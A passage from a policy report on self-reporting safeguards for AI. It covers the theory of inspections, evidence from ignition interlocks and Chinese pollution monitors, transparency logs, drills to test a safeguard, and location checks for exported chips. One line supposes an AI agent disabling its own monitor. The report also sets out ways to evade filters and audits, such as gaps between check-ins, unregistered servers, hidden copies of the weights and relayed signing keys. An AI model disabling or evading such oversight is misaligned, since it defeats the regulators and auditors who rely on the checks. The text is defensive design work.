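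Operators can also count inspections to learn when none remain. In Melvin Dresher's inspection game, an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other side sees each inspection. Suppose the recipient can make only one inspection in twelve months, and gains as much from catching a violation as it loses from missing one. Its best plan is to choose the month at random, with a probability of 1/13 for each of the first eleven months and 2/13 for the last. After the inspection, the operator can commit violations without facing another inspection until the year ends. The recipient should therefore keep some inspections in reserve and never reveal that it has used them all.

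Many early models also assume that an inspector who visits a violator always detects the violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes two errors as natural additions: flagging a legal act and missing an illegal one. Both errors affect deterrence here, because notices tell the recipient where to look.

Suppose a recipient oversees 200 sites and can carry out 20 inspections a year. If it picks sites at random, each operator has a 10% chance of a visit, which is too low to deter an operator who would gain $2 million by disabling the control. If 40 sites send notices and the recipient inspects half of them, an operator that triggers a notice has a 50% chance of a visit and an expected cost of $4.5 million. But the chance of a visit falls as notices increase, and above 90 notices a year the operator is better off disabling the control. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence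 even if nobody is wrongly punished.

Real violations have the same effect. If enough operators disable their controls at once, the inspectors can't visit them all, and disabling becomes worthwhile for everyone else. The recipient would need extra inspectors on call for when this happens. It should also reserve a few visits for sites that have sent no notice, because otherwise an operator that defeated its sensor would face no risk of inspection.

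### Alcohol ignition interlocks

An ignition interlock is a breath tester that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Courts and licensing authorities require it mainly for people with drink-driving convictions. It also records failed tests and signs of tampering, which a service centre downloads, typically every 30 days in the United States. It is therefore a safeguard that reports tampering, though slowly, and researchers have measured its effects for decades.

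*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. Most compared drivers who had interlocks with drivers who had lost their licences instead. The drivers with interlocks may have been more cautious to begin with, so randomised trials are more convincing. Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* describes two, one requiring an interlock for one year and the other for two. Sara Rahman's 2022 evaluation for BOCSAR, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, compared first-time offenders just above the blood-alcohol level that triggered an interlock order with those just below it.

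| Evidence | Reoffending with the device | Reoffending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nine non-randomised studies in Elder and colleagues | 75% lower (median) | 7% lower (median) |
| Maryland, 1,387 drivers, one year | 2.4%, against 6.7% without it | No significant difference |
| Maryland, 1,927 drivers, two years | 36% lower | 32% lower over the next two years |
| New South Wales, first-time offenders near the threshold | 86% lower | Modest effect |

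Interlocks clearly reduce drink-driving while they are installed, but the benefit usually fades after removal. The two-year Maryland trial and the Dutch programme, which also gave drivers personal feedback and education, are exceptions. According to ETSC's *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (2020), 4% of participants had a new drink-driving conviction within two years, compared with 8% of a control group. VU Amsterdam's *Alcohol interlock proves effective* (2026) reports that the effect continued for years after the programme. A regulator should still probably expect an AI company to behave well only while the safeguard is in place.

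Ignition interlocks are less useful as evidence of how well notices deter, because they stop the car as well as recording the attempt. Much of the fall in offences comes from stopping the car, which is like a kill switch on an AI chip. The studies can't separate this from the effect of drivers knowing that someone will read the record.

Few participants in alcohol interlock programmes tamper with the device. In Michigan, 97% of participants complied with the order to fit it, 0.5% removed it and 1.2% tampered with it, according to ETSC's *Alcohol interlock programme ‘effective’ in Michigan* (2015). The authorities in New South Wales recorded only 243 breaches in about five years. Of these, 82% involved driving without the device, and about 12% involved a device that was not working or that the driver had circumvented. These are only the detected breaches, but they suggest that using another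 car is easier than defeating the interlock.

Many drink-driving offenders avoid alcohol interlocks if they can. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* estimates that only 10% to 20% choose an interlock over a short licence suspension. Elder and colleagues cite a study in which about two-thirds chose the interlock when the alternative was electronically monitored house arrest. An AI company offered either a self-reporting filter or a yearly paper declaration would similarly tend to choose the declaration, so the alternative has to be more burdensome than the safeguard.

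Research on drink-driving also suggests that certainty matters more than severity. Rahman notes that random breath testing, which raises drivers' perceived risk of getting caught, has been highly effective in Australia, while prison has been no better than other penalties at preventing repeat offences. In the United States, the 24/7 Sobriety programme requires frequent alcohol tests, and anyone who fails one is detained immediately but briefly. A RAND study found strong evidence that the programme reduced criminal activity a year after arrest, according to Medical Xpress' *Innovative drunk driving program lowers risk of rearrest* (2020). A recipient with a fixed budget should therefore probably aim to apply modest penalties nearly every time.

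### China's automated pollution monitors

China's air-pollution monitors are a closer test of reporting, because they measure pollution without stopping it. Local officials' promotions depended partly on the readings. Until about 2013, city environmental bureaus collected these readings and passed them to the central government, which did not validate them. The government then connected the monitors to a system that sent readings directly to the capital and the public every hour and raised an alert when neighbouring stations' readings conflicted.

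Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze did not change, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier, and the PM10 instruments were the same as before.

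The increase was still there up to a year later. Among 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had a statistically significant rise. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not rise significantly. Neither pollutant had much influence on the index the central government used to judge officials, so deliberate under-reporting is the most likely explanation for the jump in PM10.

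This is good evidence for sending signals directly to the recipient, since the main change was that local officials no longer handled the figures first. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because the jump measures how much officials had been hiding and not whether anyone polluted less.

#### Monitors that disagreed with satellites

Automatic reporting did not end the problem. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) examined monitors inside power-plant chimneys that posted hourly readings online. In July 2014, the limit for sulphur dioxide fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in heavily polluted "key regions". The researchers checked the monitors' readings against satellite readings around 35 relatively isolated plants.

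| Region | New limit | Change on the plants' monitors | Change by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most regions | 200 | About 33% lower | About 21% lower |
| Key regions | 50 | About 51% lower | Almost none |

The monitors in the key regions recorded the largest improvement, but satellite data showed none there. Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible that plants falsified or selectively omitted data. Plants in these regions also reported substantially better compliance after gaps in their data that averaged 19 days. Another possibility is that plants shifted production to units without monitors. The researchers found no sign that higher emissions from neighbouring factories had masked a real improvement in the satellite data.

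The comparison for the key regions uses only 190 monthly observations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Reported compliance there also fell from 100% to about 50%, so many plants honestly reported missing the new limit.

Penalties for falsifying data were historically lower than penalties for breaking the pollution standard. If a plant would pay $100,000 for excess pollution but only $30,000 for a false reading, it would be better off falsifying the reading even if the authorities were sure to find out. The penalty for interfering with an AI safeguard's sensor should therefore be higher than the penalty for whatever the interference could hide.

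#### Cities and their outside monitors

City bureaus still ran the air-quality stations after automation, and some interfered with the equipment. In 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that a city then became more likely to award other contracts to the firm that monitored it. The probability rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

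After cities awarded such contracts, pollution readings from the stations fell but satellite readings did not. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. By a rough calculation, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that awarded these contracts.

Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, questions part of this interpretation. A city might hire the same firm for convenience, and satellite data at 10-kilometre resolution could miss real reductions close to a station. Yang adds that manipulation used to be free but now requires a city to pay for a contract, so the reform may have helped even if some cities got around it.

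Collusion sometimes happens. Yang describes a 2018 case in the city of Linfen in which interference lowered readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm. The environmental bureau's former director received two years in prison, and the firm was fined and lost its qualification.

### Four forms of evasion

The table groups these cases and a few others by how the evasion works. The last column lists countermeasures for an AI safeguard.

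| Form of evasion | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| False readings | Suspected at power plants in China's key regions | A second measurement that the operator can't influence |
| An intact control that no longer does its job | A US air monitor that took fewer samples when officials expected bad air | Surprise tests of the whole service |
| Collusion with the recipient | Chinese cities and their monitoring firms | A second recipient and limits on other business between the parties |
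| A move to equipment or places outside the rule | Drivers who use a car without an interlock | Duties on suppliers and a register of all equipment |

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that the sampling rate of an air monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. Local governments issue those alerts from their own forecasts, so they know in advance which days will have bad readings. A sensor that checks only whether the monitor works would not detect this drop in sampling on alert days.

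Limiting monitors' other business can reduce the number of firms willing to do the monitoring. Fisman and colleagues suggest that barring monitoring firms from city contracts might have discouraged them from bidding at all. There are so few qualified AI auditors that a complete ban on other business might leave a regulator with none. Sending each notice to two recipients would be easier, and an operator would then have to win over both.

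Operating outside the rule's scope can be legal. China judged officials by readings from several hundred river stations, each of which could detect only upstream pollution. *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, a University of Chicago paper, describes how officials tightened controls on factories just upstream of the stations and neglected those just downstream. An AI company could similarly serve a customer from a country that does not require the filter, or use chips made before the rule. Neither would trigger a notice, because no registered safeguard would have failed.

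A designer can add evasion to the basic formula. With the same 30% response rate and $10 million penalty, a company that halves the chance of a notice, from 90% to 45%, cuts its expected cost from $2.7 million to $1.35 million. Disabling the filter is then profitable again if the evasion costs less than $650,000. Testers can compare that figure with what it costs them to defeat the sensor. Most of the commercial seals that Johnston tested would have failed this comparison badly.

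### Who responds to the threat of a penalty

Deterrence works best on companies with a lot to lose. For an established AI company, the fine may be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose a $1 million fine would also lead customers to cancel contracts worth $50 million. Even with a 10% chance of a response, the expected cost would be about $4.6 million, more than the $2 million gain. Customers would only cancel if they learned of the fine and cared about it, and a customer that had asked the company to remove the filter would not care.

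Fines are much less of a deterrent to a company with few assets. A smuggler's shell company with $100,000 in the bank can't lose more than that, whatever the fine, and its owners can set up another. One remedy is to require a deposit before delivery. A buyer that had to leave $10 million with the exporter or a bank would face the same calculation as the company in the first example. Another is to penalise resellers and data-centre owners, who are easier to find and have more to lose. Prison sentences like the one in Linfen can reach the people behind a shell company if they are in a country that will prosecute them.

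Fines do not deter governments, and a state that wants chips for a weapons programme may value them far above any commercial price. A notice about a state or a determined smuggler is useful mostly as an early warning to others, as in the North Korean case.

An AI agent that disables its own monitor has no money or reputation to lose, so a penalty can influence the agent only through the company that trains and runs it.

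### Applying the evidence to AI

The Chinese studies depended on satellites, which measured the air independently of the people who reported on it. Safety filters have no comparable independent check. The recipient's secret tests are the nearest substitute, but they sample only a few requests, and a company might learn to recognise them. If an AI company's reports differed from its conduct as much as monitor readings differed from satellite readings in China's key regions, a regulator could easily miss the gap.

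Deterrence is also hard to estimate from so few cases. The interlock trials followed well over a thousand drivers, and each year some of them reoffended. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they may rarely disable a major safeguard. Several years without a notice could mean that deterrence works, that nobody had a reason to disable anything or that the sensors have failed. Operators also lack the experience to judge how likely a response is, so the recipient should publish how often it investigates notices and how long it takes.

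The gain from disabling a safeguard is probably the hardest number to estimate. A power plant's savings from turning off its pollution controls are fairly predictable, but removing a filter could gain an AI company almost nothing or win it a very large customer. If the gain were $200 million, the penalty would have to exceed $222 million, even if a notice went out 90% of the time and every notice led to a penalty. A fixed ceiling of $1 million would be far too low. A fine of 3% of turnover, the alternative maximum for many breaches of the EU's AI Act, would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. That would be enough if the regulator imposed it in at least three-quarters of the cases it heard about.

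## Testing a design before relying on it

The deterrence estimates assumed a 90% chance that switching off the filter would lead to a notice. A recipient shouldn't take that figure from the company that built the safeguard. The recipient can measure the chance by sending in testers to disable the filter many times and counting the notices that arrive.

### The assembled design

For the hosted model, the design to be tested works as follows. The recipient is an auditor that the regulator assigns.

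1. The company registers its filter, including the threshold and all other settings. The auditor checks that the filter blocks at least 95% of 1,000 secret test requests, then enters its fingerprint in two public logs.
2. Each of the company's 120 servers runs the filter in a trusted execution environment and sends the auditor an attestation every hour.
3. The auditor's computer compares the attested fingerprint with the logs. A wrong fingerprint triggers a notice immediately. Silence triggers one after three missed check-ins.
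4. The auditor repeats the secret test every day through ordinary customer accounts.
5. Before changing the filter, the company registers the new version and a start time. The auditor tests that version and logs its fingerprint before any server loads it.

### How an append-only log works

The two public logs are append-only, like those for web certificates, so nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed. This stops the company and the auditor from agreeing, after a lapse, to claim that a weaker filter had been the registered one all along.

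*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a log whose software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries, A to D, it combines the hashes of A and B, combines those of C and D, and then combines the two results. The log's keeper signs the root and publishes it. If someone later alters B, the new root won't match the copy that readers saved.

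To confirm that C is in the list, a reader can recompute the root using only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. For a list of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. Another short proof confirms that yesterday's list is the beginning of today's, so readers can check for deletions without downloading the whole list again.

A dishonest keeper could maintain two lists. It might give the auditor one that contains only the approved filter, and give a customer's software one that also contains a weaker filter. Each list is consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither the auditor nor the customer's software would detect the problem alone. If they compare copies and find two different signed roots for lists of the same length, they have proof that the keeper cheated.

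Computers called witnesses can make this comparison automatically. A witness stores the last root it saw from a log, and signs a new one only if the new list extends the old. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a log to a small online directory of encryption keys, and the users' software accepts a root only if two of three chosen witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting lists would need four signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If any three of ten witnesses were enough, however, three could sign one list and three others a conflicting one. Valsorda notes that monitors would then have to collect signatures from at least eight witnesses.

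Another trick is to give the auditor an old root, which hides whatever the keeper has added since. Valsorda's original code didn't check for this and needed about 15 more lines to do so. For the filter, the auditor could reject any root more than an hour old.

The log is probably the easiest part of the design to add. Valsorda's changes came to fewer than 500 lines, and collecting the witnesses' signatures takes less than a second. Public witnesses are available, including 15 purpose-built devices that Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes as running with trusted custodians. But witnesses don't examine what the entries contain, so someone else has to notice a bad filter in the log.

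### Web certificates and Apple's cloud

Web certificates are a working precedent for the log, but they also show that a logged problem can go unreported. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), from the internet company Cloudflare, describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, created 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, and although all 12 went into public logs, nobody raised the alarm until September 2025.

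Cloudflare runs a service that monitors these logs for its customers, yet it missed certificates for its own address. Its system did not send alerts for certificates of this type, and it had not turned alerts on for all of its domains because they were too poorly filtered for staff to keep up with. When outsiders reported the problem directly, Cloudflare misrouted the first two reports and did not respond until about 31 hours after the first. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

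Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Many browsers reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have received it, but most of the programs that use this address don't require that proof. Fina could have skipped the logs, and those programs would still have accepted the certificate. The filter's auditor must therefore treat an unlogged fingerprint as a failure, even if the company says it is harmless.

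Requiring two logs also protects against breakdowns. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware error or a cosmic ray, made one log unusable. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the retirement of another log after unrecoverable errors.

Apple has combined a public log with attestation in a large AI service. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system, which since 2024 has handled requests too demanding for an iPhone's processor. Apple publishes the fingerprints of all the software its servers run, and a user's device encrypts a request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If Apple loaded an unlogged program on a server, phones would stop sending data to that server. Staff cannot log in to the servers remotely, even during an outage, and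 an outside observer monitors the checks on new hardware.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of components there that could leak user data depends on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to fake it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert is providing attestation in addition to Google's own checks. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

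Apple's system can rely on an iPhone to refuse a bad server because the phone's user wants privacy. But a customer who asked the company to remove the filter would willingly use a server without one. The auditor therefore has to refuse such servers on the public's behalf, and can't see every request.

### The drills

The testers should be independent of both the company and the auditor, because the test covers the auditor's staff too. They run five kinds of drill.

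| Drill | What the testers do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | Remove the filter from a server | Notice within an hour |
| Filter weakened | Leave the filter running but change the service so that it blocks only 90% of dangerous requests | Notice within a day |
| Link cut | Block the server's connection to the auditor | Notice within three hours |
| Routine update | Load a version that the company registered in advance | No notice |
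| Out of hours | Trigger a notice at night, at a weekend or on a public holiday | A person responds within minutes |

The testers have to actually switch the filter off, because just sending a message that it was off would test the channel and not the sensor. To protect the public, they can first divert customers' requests so that the server receives only the testers' requests. A few of the company's engineers will have to help, but nobody on duty at either the company or the auditor should know about the drill.

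Weakening is harder for the sensor to detect. Attestation already reveals a changed threshold, so the testers should also change things that the fingerprint doesn't cover, such as the model behind the filter. Every check-in will then be valid, and only the daily secret test can reveal the problem. With 1,000 requests, that test will almost always detect a fall to 90%, but it would miss a fall to 94% on about one day in ten.

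Before each drill, the testers should write a plan that includes the date, the server and a random number, and put a cryptographic fingerprint of it in the public log. They should publish the plan itself after the drill. This prevents the company from passing off a real switch-off as a drill, and the testers from quietly leaving a failed drill out of the count.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose the safeguard misses a proportion *p* of switch-offs. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent drills is:

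(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the miss rate *p* is 5%, the chance of 60 drills without a miss is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty drills without a miss therefore give 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 5%. For other numbers of drills without a miss, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of drills.

| Drills with no misses | True miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
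| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 60 drills raises the limit to about 7.7%, and the testers would need 93 drills in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 5%. They should decide the number of drills beforehand, because testers who can keep going until the figures look good will eventually pass almost any design.

The limit applies to each kind of drill separately. Sixty drills split evenly among five kinds would give only 12 of each, and a design could pass all 12 while still missing more than a fifth of cases. Running 60 of each of the three detection drills would take 180 drills, or about nine months at one per working day. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 900 drills and more than three years. Testers could go faster by running drills on many servers at once, but if all the servers share one faulty program, 60 drills in an afternoon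 are closer to one drill repeated 60 times than to 60 independent drills.

Passing is also partly luck. A safeguard that misses 1% of switch-offs has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 drills without a miss, so a decent design may need a second attempt with a new set of drills.

### Drills and adversaries

These statistics hold if future switch-offs resemble the drills, and an operator who wants to avoid a notice will make sure the switch-off doesn't resemble them. The 60 drills might all succeed because the designer thought of those cases. An adversary needs one method the designer missed, and can then use it every time. For example, Johnston's team defeated 244 seals that had presumably satisfied their makers.

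The hourly check-in has a weakness of this kind. If it always happens on the hour, the company can switch the filter off at five past and restore it at five to, so the model runs unfiltered for 50 minutes of every hour while the auditor receives only valid messages. A designer who tested the system only by leaving the filter off until the notice arrived would miss this. One remedy is to add challenges at random times. If these averaged one an hour, they would catch a single 50-minute gap 57% of the time, and a company that repeated the trick every hour would almost certainly be caught within a day.

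So the recipient should also hire people to beat the design, give them the full plans and pay them more if they succeed. Their budget should approach the $650,000 that evasion could be worth to the company in the earlier example. If a team with much less money failed, that would be weak evidence that the company would fail too. Apple does some of this for its own system by giving researchers tools to inspect the software and paying rewards for important flaws. If the attackers find a repeatable way to beat the design, it has failed, even if it passed every drill.

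### Pass marks

The regulator should set the pass marks before the test begins. The ones below are illustrative.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Detection | No misses in 60 drills of each kind |
| Delay | One hour with the filter off, three with the link cut, 24 with the filter weakened |
| False alarms | A true rate below 12 a year |
| Independence of the channel | The company's own administrators, using all their usual powers, can't hide a disabled filter in a month of trying |
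| First human response | Within ten minutes in at least 57 of 60 out-of-hours drills, and within an hour in all 60 |

One false alarm a month is few enough for staff to investigate each one properly. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes either three months without a false alarm or a year with no more than six. False alarms caused by routine updates count toward the rate, so a company that updates its filter weekly would reach the limit if a quarter of its updates caused one.

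The daily secret test can also cause false alarms. A filter that blocks 97% of dangerous requests on average would score below the 95% floor by chance less than once in ten years. At 96%, it would do so about 17 times a year, and those false alarms alone would make the design fail. The company could make its filter stricter, or the auditor could repeat a failed test before sending a notice.

An automatic reply should not count as a human response. The person who answers should have to state which server is affected and what they will check next. Cloudflare's 31-hour delay would fail this test by a wide margin, even though its logs and reporting channel were working.

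### A result that should fail

Suppose the testers run their 180 detection drills over a year. The safeguard catches all 60 switch-offs and all 60 cut links on time, and it catches 51 of the 60 weakenings. Its overall detection rate is 95%, better than the 90% in the deterrence estimates. There are four false alarms, and the auditor's staff answer most notices within six minutes. The company asks the regulator to approve the design.

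The regulator should refuse. In 48 of the weakening drills, the testers weakened the service for everyone, and the safeguard caught every case. In the other 12, they exempted one large customer by sending its requests to a server without a filter. The safeguard caught only the three cases that used a registered server. The other nine used a spare server that had never been on the auditor's list, so no check-in was missing. The auditor's test accounts couldn't detect the exemption because their requests still went through the filter.

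The 75% miss rate matters more because exempting a valuable customer is probably the most tempting form of disabling. It brings in the customer's money and leaves the rest of the service unchanged. The company could fix the miss rate by letting the auditor compare customers' bills with the number of requests the filters counted. If a customer paid for ten million requests and the filters counted nine million, a million bypassed them. After the fix, the testers should run 60 new drills with exempted customers, as 12 would be too few.

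### A second copy of the model

Even a design that passes every test can't detect an unfiltered copy of the model somewhere else. The company might put the weights on unregistered machines and bill the customer through another firm. All 120 registered servers would keep sending accurate check-ins, every drill would succeed and the bills would match. The copy is easy to move because, at one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

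To rule out such a copy, the auditor would need:

- a complete list of the machines that could run the model, including rented ones, which someone independent has checked against chip sales, cloud contracts and electricity records
- evidence of what each of those machines was doing the whole time
- a record of every copy of the weights since training ended, with the weights encrypted so that only registered machines could open them
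- the same information from everyone else who has held the weights, such as cloud providers and business partners, and confidence that nobody has stolen them.

Apple's append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its private system is a partial precedent for the list of machines. Apple presents the ledger as a protection against supply-chain tampering. It can reveal an unapproved machine that tries to join the system, but it doesn't cover machines outside the system, where a company would hide a second copy.

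The list would also have to be almost perfect. If a company had 100,000 chips and the auditor's list covered 99.9% of them, the missing 100 would fill a dozen eight-chip servers, probably enough to serve one customer. No auditor can currently get all four kinds of evidence for a large AI company. An auditor's certificate should therefore cover only requests to the registered service, and should name the servers and filter version the testers examined.

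## AI chips that report diversion or tampering

If chips reported their own location, an auditor would have a reliable list of the machines that could run a second copy of a model, which is part of what it needs to rule one out. US lawmakers have the narrower aim of detecting when chips sold abroad end up in China. Their Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law than any other self-reporting safeguard for AI, but a few words that changed between drafts determine whether it would make chips report anything.

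### Supercomputers, machine tools and site visits

The United States has required monitoring of exported computers before. Supercomputers can help design nuclear weapons, so the US government required a safeguard plan for some foreign sales. The buyer signed the plan, and the buyer's government certified it. The plans required round-the-clock monitoring and two years of usage logs, and security staff had to report any breach to the exporter immediately. US export regulations still contain the requirement for a plan.

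Under these plans, people paid by the buyer sent the reports to someone outside the operator. A buyer that wanted to run a forbidden simulation could have told its guards not to report it.

Independent guards would be affordable for AI chips, at least at large sites. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes about 11 staff per site, so five data centres holding 100,000 chips would need 55. If each guard cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $55 per chip a year, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Persuading the host country to let in a foreign regulator's guards would be harder. Guards also make less sense for a reseller with a few dozen servers, and smugglers often use small firms.

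Some makers of precision machine tools, which can shape parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges, use a sensor instead of guards to detect when someone moves a machine. The machine then locks until the maker supplies a code, and the owner has to explain the move to get one. This works without a network connection, but the maker learns of the move only if the owner contacts it to get the machine running again, so an owner who can defeat the lock does not have to report the move.

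Officials usually check on exported goods through end-use monitoring, in which they visit the buyer to see whether the goods are at the location named in the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these checks a year in the early 2020s, with about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. That is around 100 checks per officer, on goods as varied as aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

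An inspector can still detect missing servers in a large data centre by checking a small random sample in one visit. Suppose a site has 2,500 servers with eight chips each, and 5% of the servers are missing. An inspector who picks 59 entries at random from the inventory has a 95% chance of picking at least one missing server. But the result only applies to the day of the visit, and the inspector has to check each sampled server's identity electronically, because labels and serial numbers are easy to copy.

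### How chips reach China

Recent smuggling cases show what these checks miss. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that were sent on to Malaysia. Singapore's government said at the time that it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A customs officer could easily have missed this, but relabeling does not change the identity of a chip that signs messages with its own key.

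The largest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), which draws on documents that Reuters examined, cautions that the records don't prove that any equipment reached China or identify everyone who used it. The United States put Megaspeed on a trade restrictions list on 23 November 2026. The company denies wrongdoing.

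A record of the chips' locations could show whether they went to China, but not who used them. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, and those chips could still pass a location check because they haven't moved. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) includes a warning from the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

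### What a location check can prove

A location check gets its distance limit from the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server, called a landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and each signal has to go out and come back:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

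| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | 450 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A cautious recipient would use the figures in the last column, because a smuggler might have access to radio or satellite links, which can carry signals faster than fibre.

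Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the licensed data centre is just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 450 km of the landmark, even on the cautious figures. Hainan island, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there. But the reply doesn't prove the chip is in the licensed building, or even in Malaysia.

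The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and the chip might take that long just to sign its reply. Adding landmarks can narrow down a wide area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them, but it doesn't remove the signing delay. Inspections would probably work better in Hanoi.

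Delaying a reply only makes the chip look farther away, so an owner could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Brazil but not in Johor.

The distance limit holds only while the signing key stays inside the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Johor to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer behind to receive the challenges. That computer can answer at once if it has the key. Otherwise it has to forward each challenge to the chip and wait for the signature, which adds about 26 milliseconds over 2,600 km of fibre. If every chip has a different key, a smuggler with 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys, unless one flaw exposes them all. Location checks may therefore eventually need the protective enclosures that flexHEG proposes, although software checks could start without them.

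### From a duty to report to permission to require it

The Chip Security Act began with a compulsory report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from July 2025, required anyone with an export licence for these chips to tell BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" of any of the following:

- the chip was somewhere other than the location in the licence application
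- someone had diverted it to another user
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, including by disabling or deceiving the location check.

This duty covered most of what a regulator would want to know, but it depended on the exporter finding out. An exporter that avoided asking questions would have had little to report. A missed check-in probably isn't credible information, because the chip may have failed.

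The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version of the bill 42–0 in March 2026. This version required a security mechanism that could reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", whereas the bill had earlier focused on whether the chip was at its licensed location. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Department names.

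One draft from June 2026 directed the Commerce Department to write a rule that "includes" a requirement to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, made that requirement optional, with a rule that "may include" it. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the bill's sponsor in the House.

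The June trigger is better for a self-reporting safeguard than the 2025 trigger because it makes silence a reason to report, so an exporter couldn't avoid the duty by not investigating. But under the final June wording, the Commerce Department could lawfully write a rule with no reporting requirement.

The narrower focus on destinations would also leave some diversion unreported. Suppose a customer moves chips from a licensed data centre in Malaysia to an unlicensed one in Thailand and rents them to a Chinese developer. Under the 2025 draft, an exporter with credible information about the move would have had to report the new location and, if someone else now had the chips, the new user. Under the June text, the mechanism would confirm that the chips weren't in China, and no report would be required.

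#### The permitted mechanisms

The June text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, and the choice can differ by region and by company.

| Mechanism | How it works | If a chip leaves the day after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Audits or inventories | Someone periodically visits the approved site | Nobody outside may know until the next visit |
| Company attestations | A US-based company, one of its subsidiaries or another body the department considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips | The department depends on the company to notice and admit it |
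| Location pings | The chip replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware | The next reply is late or missing |
| Other mechanisms | Anything that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Depends on the mechanism |

Only location pings resemble the check-ins of a self-reporting safeguard. Company attestations, unlike the hardware-signed attestations that identify a program, are statements by an organisation that controls the chips. They make sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, because it has a lot to lose. Unlike the 2025 draft, the June text requires such a company to keep secure control of the chips through repair and disposal, which are obvious opportunities to report a working chip as scrap.

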